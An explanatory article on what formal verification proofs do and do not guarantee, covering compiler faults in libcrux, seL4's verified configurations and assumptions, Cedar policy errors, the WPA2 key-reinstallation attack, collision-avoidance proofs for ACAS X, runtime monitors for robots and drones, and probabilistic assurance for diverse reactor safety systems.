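The function should not swap the two values if the 8-bit selector is 0. The processor keeps the selector in a register, and the faulty instruction compared 32 bits of that register with 0. Rust defines only the lowest 8 of those bits, so the other 24 can hold anything. If the selector is 0 but the register contains 256, whose lowest 8 bits are all zero, the comparison gives "not equal" and the function swaps the values.

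The fault depended on what earlier instructions had left in the register, so the same source code could pass its tests in one build and fail in another. Since version 0.0.6, the code tests only the lowest 8 bits. RustSec rates the fault 8.2 out of 10, entirely because it could stop a program from working rather than reveal a secret.

As with libcrux's earlier mistake in SHA-3, only some processors ran the faulty code. Cryptographic libraries often contain several versions of an algorithm and choose one for the processor, either during compilation or when the program starts. Each version needs its own proof. The choice must also be correct, because a program that wrongly detects support for an instruction will crash when it reaches that instruction, even inside verified code.

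The most direct way to avoid trusting a compiler is to prove something about the compiled program. Anthropic did this for the 123 libraries mentioned earlier. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof covering everything a Linux process does while running one 64-bit x86 program, including the C library code built into it. But these theorems are about particular machine code, so anyone who recompiles the source and gets different bytes needs a new proof.

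Such proofs also depend on a model of the processor. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of code that reads an array element only after checking that its position is inside the array. With a reasonable model, someone could prove that this code never loads data from beyond the array into the cache. In January 2018 the Spectre attack showed that many processors do load such data, because they start the read before finishing the check.

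### Why a proof has to be rerun

A developer can break a proof's assumptions without editing the verified file. The function that Ho and colleagues verified calculates remainders modulo 3,329 for inputs below 6,658. Suppose a caller adds two remainders and passes the sum to the function. Each remainder is at most 3,328, so the sum is at most 6,656 and meets the precondition. If a developer then changes the caller to add three remainders, the sum can reach 9,984. The function's proof still passes, but the theorem no longer covers every call.

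If the caller also has a proof, rerunning that proof will expose the mistake. Teams therefore need to recheck everything that depends on the changed code, not just the edited file.

The seL4 project lists formal verification among its requirements for contributions, according to bestpractices.dev, and runs hundreds of tests on every change. Rerunning verification automatically helps only if the build checks the proofs, which libcrux's build did not do for its slow modules. Timing needs a separate check because a new compiler can introduce a timing leak without making any proof fail. Schneider and colleagues recommend that libraries publish a list of the compilers, settings and processors they have been tested with, and that developers keep testing as new compilers appear.

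### Which seL4 has the proofs?

The seL4 proofs apply to particular configurations, each with a fixed processor type, board and set of optional features. The table combines seL4's *Verified Configurations*, as of May 2026, with later results from Proofcraft.

| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMv7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ARMv7 with floating point | Yes | No | No |
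| ARMv7 with virtual machines | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm with virtual machines | Yes | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V with mixed-criticality scheduling | Yes, since June 2026 | No | No |
| ARMv7 with mixed-criticality scheduling | In progress | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No |

Mixed-criticality scheduling lets critical software, such as a car's braking software, share a processor with less important programs and still get the processor time it needs. Supporting it required extensive changes to the kernel, so the proof took years. Proofcraft is now adapting that proof to 64-bit Arm.

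Engineers can't combine entries from different rows of the table. No verified configuration has both mixed-criticality scheduling and a proof of confidentiality, and until August 2026 none had both virtual machines and a proof of confidentiality. Only the basic ARMv7 configuration is listed with a proof that reaches the machine code, so users of the others have to trust the compiler or check its output in some other way. Multicore seL4, in which one kernel manages several processor cores, isn't in the table.

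It can also be hard to find out what has been proved. In May 2026, the official list still showed the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm as in progress, although Proofcraft had announced that proof in April 2025.

Even a verified configuration has assumptions. seL4 lists these:

- About 340 lines of assembly are correct (the figure is for Arm).
- The hardware behaves as the model predicts, within its operating conditions.
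- The assembly code manages the processor's caches correctly, including the cache of address translations.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code load the kernel and put it into a valid initial state.
- The developers have found all the conditions under which the kernel's own use of virtual memory is safe. The proof tool doesn't force them to be complete here.
- No device other than the processor and its memory-management unit accesses memory directly, or any device that does so behaves properly.
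- For confidentiality, the model includes every way for information to leak. The developers know that this is false, because the model leaves out timing.

The assumption about devices is probably the easiest one to break by accident. Network cards and disks commonly write straight to memory, which is called direct memory access. If a faulty driver gives such a device the wrong address, the device can overwrite the kernel. seL4's developers therefore say that the drivers for these devices must be verified. Many processors have a unit that limits which memory a device can reach, but none of the verified configurations takes it into account. An engineer who adds an ordinary network card with an unverified driver therefore adds that driver to the trusted computing base. The confidentiality theorem was originally stricter and required direct memory access to be disabled, according to NICTA (2013),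 the research organisation where the kernel's developers then worked.

The kernel's record suggests that the assumptions deserve this attention. seL4 reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the roughly 10,000 verified lines since the team finished the proof in 2009. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified kernel code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. They also found defects in unverified configurations, such as the multicore one. The developers reported these findings themselves and didn't say how many defects they found, so we can't compare rates.

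### A timetable compiled into the kernel

The security theorems also depend on how people configure the system. For integrity, they require that isolated components have no write access to each other's memory. For confidentiality, they require the programs to be in different domains, which are groups of programs that take turns on the processor according to a schedule. If an engineer puts two programs in the same domain, the theorems don't guarantee that one can't learn the other's secrets.

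Until 2026, the timetable was a C file that developers compiled into the kernel. Changing the timetable meant recompiling the kernel, and the proof about the original kernel did not cover the new one. *Runtime Domain Schedules* (Klein, Kolanski and Zupancic, 2025) explains that this made it impossible to supply a verified kernel and let customers choose their own timetable.

The system also had to keep the same timetable for as long as it ran. Virtual machines need long turns while they start, but short turns afterwards so that each domain can respond quickly. An aircraft may need one timetable on the ground and another in the air. Developers therefore had to accept a compromise timetable or give up the domains, which also meant losing the confidentiality guarantee.

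seL4 (2026) announced a solution in version 15.0.0, on 31 March. The kernel now keeps a list of turns, which an authorised program can fill in after the kernel has started. A pair of zeros ends each timetable. For example, the list might contain:

0: domain 1 for 500 ticks
1: domain 2 for 500 ticks
2: (0, 0)
3: domain 1 for 10 ticks
4: domain 2 for 10 ticks
5: (0, 0)

The kernel starts at entry 0 and returns there when it reaches the zeros in entry 2, so each domain runs for 500 ticks at a time. Once the virtual machines have started, the authorised program changes the starting point to entry 3, which shortens each turn to 10 ticks without changing the kernel. According to seL4's *CAmkES Version camkes-3.12.0 Release* (2026), developers can now write the schedule in the same description as the system's components.

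A program needs a special capability to change the list or the starting point. Klein and colleagues say the existing confidentiality proof carries over if the system deletes this capability after start-up or never uses it again. This condition suits a system with one permanent timetable. A system that switches timetables in flight has to keep the capability, so its designers apparently need another argument that the switch itself doesn't reveal anything.

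### A correct engine and a mistaken rule

With seL4, the difficulty is staying within the conditions of the proof. Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, shows how things can go wrong even when every condition holds. A program queries Cedar's engine to find out whether a user may perform an action on a resource, and the engine answers by applying rules the customer wrote. Amazon's engineers modelled the engine in Lean and proved that the model allows a request only if some "permit" rule matches, and that a matching "forbid" rule always takes priority. Customers run a separate engine written in Rust, which the engineers compare with the model on large numbers of random inputs.

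Suppose a company wants its auditors to be able to read payroll files. An administrator writes:

```
permit (principal in Group::"Auditors",
        action,
        resource in Folder::"Payroll");
```

The second line doesn't name an action, so the rule matches every action, and an auditor who asks to delete a payroll file gets permission. The engine's answer is right, because a "permit" rule matches the request and no "forbid" rule does. Both theorems hold, and a proof about the Rust code wouldn't have helped. The administrator should have written `action == Action::"read"`.

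No proof about the engine can find this mistake, because the engine has no information about what the company wanted. But someone can state the intention separately, for example as "no auditor can delete a payroll file", and use a tool to check the rules against it. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, does something similar for the programs that decide which address it returns when someone looks up a website. Different teams' systems can disagree about the right address, so Cloudflare tries to prove properties of these programs for every possible query, as Larisch, Ahmad and Fayed describe in *How we prevent conflicts in authoritative DNS configuration using formal verification*.

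This catches contradictions and broken promises, but only for properties someone thought to write down. An administrator who forgot that rules can allow deletion might not think to ask about deletion either.

### The Wi-Fi key that devices installed twice

In 2017 most protected Wi-Fi networks used a standard called WPA2. When a phone joins such a network, it and the access point exchange four messages, known as a handshake, to agree on a new encryption key. In 2005 researchers published a proof that the key stays secret and that an attacker can't forge the messages. They wrote the proof without a proof checker, but a later attack on WPA2 did not depend on any mistake in their reasoning.

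When the phone receives the third message, it replies with the fourth and then installs the key. Radio messages often get lost, so the access point resends the third message if it doesn't receive the fourth. Many devices reinstalled the same key when they received the third message again, which also reset the counter that supplies a nonce for each packet.

Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens realised that an attacker within radio range could cause this deliberately by blocking the fourth message. If the phone has already encrypted packets with nonces 1, 2 and 3, it uses them again with the same key after the reset. As with the counter in hpke-rs, someone who knows one packet can then read another that used the same nonce, but here the attacker can force the repetition.

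Some Android and Linux devices were much more vulnerable. Their software erased the key from memory after installing it, so the second time it installed a key of all zeros. An attacker could then easily decrypt the device's traffic.

Everything in the 2005 proof remained true, because the attacker never learned the key that the two sides had agreed on and never forged a handshake message. The proof covered the agreement on a key but not how often a device installs it. The vulnerable devices were following the standard. Windows and iPhones largely escaped this form of the attack because they ignored the repeated third message, which the standard required them to accept. The simple remedy was to prevent a device from reinstalling a key that it is already using.

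A machine-checked proof against the same specification would not have revealed the problem either. To reveal it, the specification would have had to forbid a device from using a nonce twice with the same key, and the model would have had to include the lost messages and the counter.

### Any command from an authorised user

The HACMS designers deliberately left operators' mistakes out of the aircraft's security requirements. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any command, including one that crashes the aircraft. They thought it would be wrong to decide in advance what the legitimate user of a military drone might need to do. The requirements therefore cover whether a command is well formed and comes from an authorised user, not whether it is sensible.

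This is a reasonable choice for a military aircraft, whose crew may have good reasons to destroy it. But it means the proofs can't stop an operator from mistyping an altitude and sending the drone into a hillside. The operator's message is genuine, the encryption works and the kernel delivers the message to the right component. On the quadcopter, the team had even proved that every genuine message that reached the drone would get to the motor controller, and that includes mistaken ones.

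The same assumption covers an attacker who impersonates an authorised user. Cofer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no straightforward defence against this. A system could ask for confirmation of dangerous commands or require a second person to approve them, but a crew may not have time for either in an emergency.

There is very little evidence about how often operators cause failures in systems with verified parts. The studies of CompCert, the distributed systems and libcrux looked for faults in code, specifications and tools. The HACMS red team attacked the aircraft but didn't record the mistakes of ordinary crews over months of use. seL4's record of defects since 2009 covers the kernel, so it wouldn't include a customer's mistake in giving a component too many rights.

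There is slightly more evidence that people misunderstand what the proofs promise. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot searched Google for pages that mention seL4 together with terms such as "unhackable", "hack-proof" or "bug free", and got more than 8,300 results. The number is rough, since some of those pages may have used the words to deny such claims. Murray and van Oorschot compare a proof's assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy, and add that non-experts cannot check them. An operator who believes a system is unhackable may well be less careful with passwords and settings, but nobody seems to have measured this.

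## What changes when the system includes sensors, motors and physics?

A vehicle with correct software and a careful operator can still crash if its brakes are weaker than the designers assumed. Proofs about controllers have the same "if A holds, G holds" form as other proofs, but part of A describes the physical world. Engineers can measure a brake's performance in tests, but those measurements don't prove how it will perform next winter.

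### A correct controller on a slippery road

Suppose a vehicle is travelling towards an obstacle at 20 m/s. If its brakes slow it by a metres per second every second, its stopping distance from speed v is:

v² / (2a)

A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s and decelerating at 8 m/s² stops in 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m. Someone can then prove that the vehicle stops in time if its brakes always deliver at least that deceleration and the controller applies them 25 m before the obstacle.

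Now put the vehicle on a surface that allows only 4 m/s². It needs 50 m to stop and has 25. Its speed when it reaches the obstacle is:

√(20² − 2 × 4 × 25) = √200, or about 14 m/s

That is about 50 km/h. There is no error in the code or the proof.

Researchers model such machines as hybrid systems, which combine a program's separate decisions with continuous motion described by differential equations. A typical theorem has this form:

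φ → [(ctrl; plant)*] ψ

If the system starts in a state that satisfies φ, then ψ holds however often the controller acts (ctrl) and the physical world responds (plant). The 8 m/s² figure is in the plant part. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that the theorem applies to the real machine only as far as the model is adequate.

The designers could assume 4 m/s² instead and brake at 50 m. The vehicle would then brake needlessly early on dry roads. It would still crash on ice that allowed only 1 m/s², where it needs 200 m to stop.

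### Paris line 14

Line 14 of the Paris metro has run without drivers since October 1998. Engineers developed its safety software using the B method. In B, engineers write a specification in logic and set theory and refine it in steps until it is close to ordinary code. *The CLEARSY Safety Platform* (2020) describes what they must prove along the way, including that the required properties hold when the program starts and that every operation preserves them.

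According to *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020), the line 14 software has over 110,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada. After the proof was complete, nobody found a bug during validation, on-site testing, or more than 20 years of service.

This is one of the longest good records of any verified software, but it comes from people who apply the method professionally, and it covers only software bugs, not other incidents on the line. No one built the same system without proofs for comparison. The proofs cover the software, so the engineers needed other evidence that the trains' brakes and position sensors work. B programs can also run alongside conventionally developed code.

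A metro is also unusually well suited to such a proof. Line 14 runs underground on its own track, with doors along the platform edge, so its trains are rarely exposed to weather or pedestrians, unlike vehicles on most roads.

Some physical assumptions reach the software as data. A train controller that has the wrong gradient for a stretch of track will calculate the wrong stopping distance, even if its code is correct. *Programming in B* (Leuschel, 2024) lists data validation as a separate use of B, alongside developing software and analysing whole systems. It also reports that Siemens has adapted the line 14 product for many other lines, and that around 100 metro lines use an Alstom system whose code generation relies on B, but it gives no fault records for these lines.

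### ACAS X and 15 billion counterexamples

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, to replace TCAS. If another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X advises the pilot to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. It selects the advice using a large table of scores, which its designers computed by weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts.

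Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, analysed a version of the table with the development team. They couldn't prove that ACAS X prevents every near-collision (two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically), because the aircraft may already be too close for any advice to help. So they worked out a safe region for each advisory, meaning the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory will avoid the other aircraft. They used a theorem prover to prove that the regions are correct, then compared them with the table's advice.

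*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reuses one of the theorems, gives its general form. If the encounter starts in a safe region, and every new advisory passes the safe-region test, no collision occurs. The 2015 analysis makes these assumptions:

- The system has perfect information about the positions and speeds of both aircraft.
- Neither aircraft turns, and the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed.
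- The pilot starts to comply within a set time (at most five seconds for most advisories) and accelerates up or down at a quarter of the strength of gravity or more.
- The pilot keeps following the advisory until a new one arrives.

Pilots using TCAS have broken the last two. Over Überlingen in 2002, TCAS and an air traffic controller gave one crew opposite instructions. The crew followed the controller, and their plane collided with another.

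The comparison covered all 648,591,384,375 points in the table. With a three-second delay in the pilot's response, about 15.2 billion of them (2.3%) were counterexamples, where the table's advice failed the test but some other advice would have passed. The remaining 97.7% include points where no available advice passed, so they were not all safe.

One counterexample shows how advice can create a danger. The pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. Another aircraft, 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet higher, is descending at the same rate. The horizontal gap closes at 180 feet per second, so they reach the same horizontal position after about 22 seconds. Without advice, their altitudes cross well before then, and they pass about 1,000 feet apart. The table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at once, the aircraft pass within 67 feet of each other vertically and less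 than a foot horizontally.

The analysts traced this case largely to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers began improving them.

Most counterexamples are less alarming. ACAS X often gives mild advice first and strengthens it later, but the first analysis assumed that the pilot would follow the first advisory forever. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, proved a second set of regions that allow a later correction. The number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million (at most 0.14% of the points), depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. Not all of these are real dangers, because the regions exclude some situations that would end safely.

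The developers had independently found one of the flaws through simulation. The proofs made it possible to check every point in the table, which took about eight days on 480 processor cores. But in flight the system calculates scores between the points, which the comparison did not cover. The later paper therefore describes the comparison as a thorough test, not a verification.

The theorem doesn't depend on the table, so it still holds when the product changes. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) cites work that trained a neural network to approximate the table using less storage. The safe regions would still be valid for such a network, but someone would have to compare the network's advice with those regions again.

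### Checking the model while the machine runs

The ACAS X team checked the advice before flight and had to assume that the pilot and both aircraft would behave as the model predicts. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, describe a way to check such assumptions during operation. They derive monitors from the verified model, along with proofs that the monitors are correct. There are three kinds:

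- A model monitor checks whether the latest measurements are possible according to the model.
- A controller monitor checks each decision before it reaches the motors or valves.
- A prediction monitor checks whether a decision will stay safe until the next one, even if the physical behaviour differs from the model by up to a stated amount.

If a check fails, the system switches to a fallback action, such as stopping. An older design, Simplex, also switches to a backup controller, but it does not use monitors derived by proof from a model of the physics.

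The main example is a controller that must keep a water tank from overflowing. If the tank's capacity is 100 litres, the gauge reads 99.5 and the controller acts at least once a second, it can safely add at most 0.5 litres per second. If the gauge can be wrong by 0.2 litres, the tank may already contain 99.7, so the limit falls to 0.3. The model can include known errors like this one, but only by making the controller more cautious.

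Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, extended the proofs down to machine code and tried the result on a small robot. The robot's top speed is 25 cm/s, and its controller runs at least every 0.22 seconds, so it can travel up to 5.5 cm between decisions. The controller monitor lets it drive only if the obstacle is at least that far away. An unverified program can choose the speed, because the monitor replaces any unsafe choice with a stop.

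One test used a faulty program that jumped to full speed near the obstacle. The fallback took over at about 4.6 cm, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm away.

The guarantee is weaker when the environment violates the physical assumptions. A second monitor checks the measured distance after each step and raises an alarm if, for example, the obstacle rushes towards the robot. The verified program then stops its control loop and hands over to fallback code. Bohrer and colleagues acknowledge that no fallback can be guaranteed safe once all the physical assumptions have failed. They report in the text that the fallback kept the simulated robot safe in such cases, but the caption of one plot refers to collisions that the environment caused.

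The proof also assumes that the sensors are exact. The sensor driver is unverified code, and the robot's distance readings can be wrong by up to 3 cm, so the team added a safety margin of about 3 cm. The margin is sensible, but the theorem, taken literally, doesn't describe the robot they tested. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors don't reveal their exact state.

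### Commands that are valid and harmful

An attacker can also use physics against a machine whose software is working as designed. Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, studied attacks on drones through commands that the communication protocol allows. They assume the attacker controls the ground station, so can send properly authenticated commands. They also assume the attacker has taken over some software on the drone, such as Linux's network drivers, but not the flight-control software.

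They tested three attacks on ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used flight-control programs:

- PX4 lets the ground station raise the limit on how fast the drone tilts forwards or backwards from 220 to as much as 1,800 degrees per second. Earlier researchers had found that 221 could cause a crash if certain other settings were high, although each setting was within its own permitted range.
- ArduPilot's documentation says that the parachute should open only when the drone isn't climbing, but the software doesn't enforce this. An attacker can open it during a climb.
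- The ground station announces how many waypoints it will send and then sends a different number. The drone may later fly parts of an old route.

Isolation like that on the HACMS aircraft doesn't stop these commands, because they arrive through the permitted channel from an authorised station. A monitor called DATUM can reject them, but on an ordinary Linux system an attacker with full administrator rights can bypass it. The team combined isolation with DATUM. seL4 keeps the network software in one virtual machine and the flight-control software in another, and every command between them has to pass through DATUM.

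DATUM detected all three attacks. Isolation caused most of the extra delay.

| | ArduPilot: delay | ArduPilot: memory | PX4: delay | PX4: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux only | 3.4 ms | 39 MB | 1.0 ms | 90 MB |
| With seL4 isolation | 3.8 ms | 71 MB | 6.7 ms | 121 MB |
| With isolation and DATUM | 4.1 ms | 85 MB | 6.9 ms | 135 MB |

The evidence is still thin because all the tests ran in simulation, with one example of each kind of attack, and Amorim and colleagues don't report how often DATUM would reject legitimate commands. They do mention that a skilled operator might open the parachute at a forbidden moment to avoid a head-on crash.

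The monitor also needs correct rules about physics, which are hard to write. For the tilt attack, the paper suggests limiting the tilt rate to a constant multiplied by three of the drone's other settings. As printed, this rule appears to be backwards. The crash happened when two of those settings were high, but the formula allows faster tilting as they rise. One of the three is zero by default, and at that value the rule would allow no tilting. The team may have tested a different rule, but proving that DATUM enforces the printed one wouldn't make the drone safe.

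### Which assumptions can a monitor check in time?

A monitor is useful only if it detects a problem while a safe action is still available.

| Assumption | Possible check | In time to act? |
|---|---|---|
| The controller chooses a permitted speed | Compare the choice with the limit | Yes, before the motors receive it |
| The controller runs often enough | Read a clock | Usually, if there is some spare distance |
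| The pilot follows the advice | Watch the vertical speed | Sometimes, if stronger advice can still help |
| The obstacle doesn't rush towards the vehicle | Compare successive distances | Only with enough spare distance |
| The brakes deliver 8 m/s² | Measure the deceleration | Often not |
| The sensor is accurate | Compare it with a different kind of sensor | Only if the two disagree early enough |
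| The model covers conditions nobody has tested | None in general | No |

In the braking example, a monitor can detect the slippery surface too late for the vehicle to stop before the obstacle. Suppose the vehicle starts braking 25 m from the obstacle and the monitor measures its deceleration for half a second. On the slippery surface, the speed falls to 18 m/s instead of 16 m/s, which reveals the problem, but the obstacle is then 15.5 m away and the vehicle needs another 40.5 m to stop. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² earlier in the journey might not have revealed the problem either, because the surface allows up to 4 m/s². The controller would have to test the brakes hard beforehand, get information about the surface from another source, or allow 50 m for stopping from the start.

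Motors are easier to check than emergency brakes or parachutes, because a machine uses its motors all the time and can compare each command with the resulting movement. Emergency equipment may sit unused for months, so a fault can stay hidden until someone needs it.

Sensors are harder still, since the monitor usually gets its information from them. Suppose the distance sensor on the VeriPhy robot sticks at 75 cm. The controller monitor allows the robot to drive, because 75 is more than 5.5. The second monitor raises an alarm only if the measured distance is too small or the controller runs late, so it also accepts the reading, and the robot drives into the wall without an alarm.

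A stricter monitor could require the distance to shrink by exactly as much as the robot has moved. It would detect the stuck sensor, but it would also raise false alarms, because the readings can be off by 3 cm and the robot moves only about 5 cm between them. It would also raise an alarm when an obstacle moves away, which is harmless and which the robot handled well in the experiments. A second sensor of a different kind would help more, unless the same dust, fog or attacker affects both.

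Designers have to choose a limit on how far reality may depart from the model in untested conditions. Mitsch and Platzer show that without such a limit, no monitor can guarantee safety between measurements. Designers base the limit on tests and judgement. For instance, the VeriPhy robot's sensor detected about 94% of obstacles indoors against a white background, but that figure may not hold for a dark wall in sunlight.

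## Can the assurance of the whole system be measured?

The VeriPhy robot had a proof about its controller, a measured detection rate for its sensor, and a safety margin that its designers chose by judgement. There is no obvious way to combine these into one figure for the whole robot. Testing the finished product can confirm only modest reliability targets. Regulators want the worst aircraft failures to happen less often than about once in a billion flight hours, and *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) cites an estimate that testing software to that standard could take 114,000 years.

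Engineers therefore settle for less direct assessments. They can estimate an upper bound on how much a proof could help, calculate the system's probability of failure from its parts, or write an argument that draws on several kinds of evidence.

### A ceiling on what a proof can remove

Suppose a program has 200 harmful faults, 10 of them in the part to be verified. A perfect proof removes those 10 and leaves the other 190, or 95%. In general, the proof can remove no more than the share of harmful faults in the verified part, however strong the theorem is.

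A rough real-world value for f in cryptography comes from *Why does cryptographic software fail?* (2014), which covers 269 vulnerabilities reported between January 2011 and May 2014. Of these, 17% were in cryptographic libraries and 83% were in applications that misused a library. Perfect libraries would have prevented about 46 of the 269. That count probably understates their value, because a fault in a library can affect every program that uses it.

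The upper limit is lower for proofs of weaker properties, such as memory safety. *Cryptography in the Wild* reports that memory-safety problems caused or worsened 48.4% of the vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries written in C and C++. If the same share applied to the older sample, proofs of memory safety in the libraries would have helped with about 8% of the 269 vulnerabilities. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different data.

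Against an attacker, even a 5% improvement may be optimistic. An attacker needs only one usable fault, and 190 are left.

### When a small part contains faults elsewhere

The ceiling holds only if verifying a part does no more than remove that part's own faults. A kernel that enforces isolation also limits the harm from faults in other code. If the 10 faults were in the kernel, and the verified kernel also made 40% of the other 190 harmless, only 114 harmful faults would remain.

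Biggs, Lee and Heiser estimated this effect for Linux in *The Jury Is In* (2018). They assessed how each of the 115 Linux vulnerabilities rated critical as of late 2017 would affect a security-critical application if Linux's services ran as separate programs on seL4. Two authors judged each case independently, and the third settled disagreements.

Heiser's blog post *microkernels really do improve security* (microkerneldude, 2018) explains that splitting the system into separate programs would have eliminated 33 (29%) of the 112 vulnerabilities that could be assessed, even with an unverified microkernel. One of these was an arithmetic error in a driver for wireless USB devices, which let attackers write into kernel memory. As a separate program, the driver couldn't have reached that memory.

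With a verified microkernel, the figure rises to 40%. The extra cases include a fault in how some Nexus phones handled certain memory pages. The kernel itself manages memory pages, so an unverified microkernel could have had the same fault. In total, 96% of the vulnerabilities would have been eliminated or become less than critical.

seL4 has roughly one line of code for every 2,600 in Linux at the time, so its value is far greater than its share of the code. But most of the benefit comes from the separation, and the proof adds only 11 percentage points. These are also best-case figures. Nobody had built an seL4 system with all of Linux's functions, and Biggs and colleagues assumed a bug-free application designed to protect itself from faulty services. Heiser is also one of seL4's main advocates.

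Containment works best when the system's structure can enforce the desired property. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein et al.) warns that the benefit shrinks if the property depends on too many trusted components, or on very large ones.

### A backup that may be perfect

The Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain has two systems that can shut down its reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it is free of faults. The backup is much simpler and doesn't depend on software. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) uses this design to show how a claim about correctness can become part of a probability.

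If two complex systems each fail on 1 demand in 1,000 (a demand is an occasion when the reactor must shut down), both will fail together on 1 in a million only if their failures are independent. Experiments have shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. If the two systems failed on exactly the same demands, both would fail on 1 in 1,000, and the backup would prevent no failures.

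Littlewood and Rushby describe the backup with a different kind of probability. Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The whole system fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
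2. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so the probability of system failure is at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. This is pessimistic, because it treats an imperfect B as failing whenever A does.
3. B's imperfection is a fact about B as a whole, not about one demand. If pA is known, learning that B has a flaw somewhere doesn't change the chance that A fails this time. The two events are therefore independent, and their probabilities can be multiplied:

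P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

If A fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect, the system fails on at most 1 demand in a million. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) explain a similar result by drawing balls from two urns. For the numbers above, one urn would hold 10,000 demands, one of which defeats A, and the other would hold 100 programs that a team might have written for B, one of them flawed. Only one of the million pairs combines the demand that defeats A with the flawed program.

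The result has several conditions:

- Either system must be able to make the plant safe by itself. A verified cipher in a browser isn't a backup in this sense, because it can't take over when the rest of the browser fails.
- "Perfect" means that B never has a critical failure. A valid proof isn't enough if the specification is wrong.
- The demands must be random. An attacker who can find the demands that defeat A makes A's failure certain, which leaves only the 1 in 100.
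- A and B must not share anything that could defeat both, such as a sensor or a misunderstood requirement.

The last condition is hard to meet, so Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for common causes. They suggest 1 in 100,000, a limit that British nuclear regulators recommend. The bound in the example then becomes:

1/100,000 + 1/1,000,000 = 11 in a million

Common causes account for ten of those eleven, so even if better proofs made B's imperfection a hundred times less likely, the total would fall by only about 9%.

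An Airbus A340 had a common-cause failure in 2005. Two of its engines stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel computer in charge was producing the right commands but couldn't send them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the plane's warning computer acted on that device's alarm only if both fuel computers had failed.

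The formula also leaves out false alarms. In 1997 the pilots of an Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays went blank. A monitor had treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as faulty data and triggered a reset, but the plane was rolling that fast. The monitor met its specification, so proving its code correct wouldn't have helped.

### Where would the 1 in 100 come from?

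Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience assessing the probability that a program is imperfect. They chose 1 in 100 as a cautious figure and consider values down to 1 in 10,000 credible.

Rushby suggests how an assessor might divide up the risk for a small, simple program with a proof. The biggest concern is that someone has written the requirements or assumptions incorrectly in logic, followed by gaps in what the proof covers. Rushby thinks careful checking could reduce each of these two risks to about 1 in 10,000, and the risk of a faulty proof tool to 1 in 100,000. The three add up to about 1 in 4,800.

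The ranking fits the faults found in HACL* and libcrux, where specifications and gaps caused more trouble than the proof checker. Rushby's figures look optimistic, because HACL* alone had two wrong specifications and contains far fewer than 10,000 algorithms. A reactor backup may be simpler than a cryptographic library, but the figures come from judgement, and there is no record of thousands of such programs to check them against.

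Assessors might be able to estimate the probability that a program is imperfect from experience. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, interpret this probability as the share of imperfect programs among all those that the same development process might produce for the same problem. Earlier products of that process then provide evidence, but nobody knows which of them were perfect, only which have worked without failing so far.

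Testing B itself has a similar problem. If an assessor starts with only limited beliefs about B, then in the worst case even endless successful tests add no confidence that it is perfect, because a tiny failure rate would explain them equally well. The 2017 paper by Zhao and colleagues therefore replaces perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability below some small limit ε. The bound becomes:

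ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

If ε is 1 in 10 million, the result in the example is about 1.1 in a million, almost as good as before. If ε is 1 in 10,000, the result rises to about 1 in 10,000, no better than A alone.

Assessors can also state how sure they are of each number. Littlewood and Rushby cite a rule for combining these judgments: "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% sure that pA is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% sure that pB is too, they can be at least 85% sure that the system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100 million. The rule works even if the two doubts are related, but assessors still need a believable figure for pB.

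### How a proof fits into an assurance case

An assurance case starts with a claim about the system, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. It doesn't need a number for every part. In many industries, a company has to present an assurance case about safety, called a safety case, before it can put a dangerous system into use. In *What Use is Verified Software?*, Rushby (2007) expects that a proof will rarely be the only evidence, because it may cover only some parts of the system or leave out important properties.

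Take the claim that a server acts only on requests that fit a published format.

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The parser accepts only what the format description allows | Machine-checked proof |
| The description matches the published format | Expert review, and examples from the standard |
| Every request goes through the parser | Automatic analysis of the server's code |
| The compiled program behaves like the source code | Tests on the real machine |

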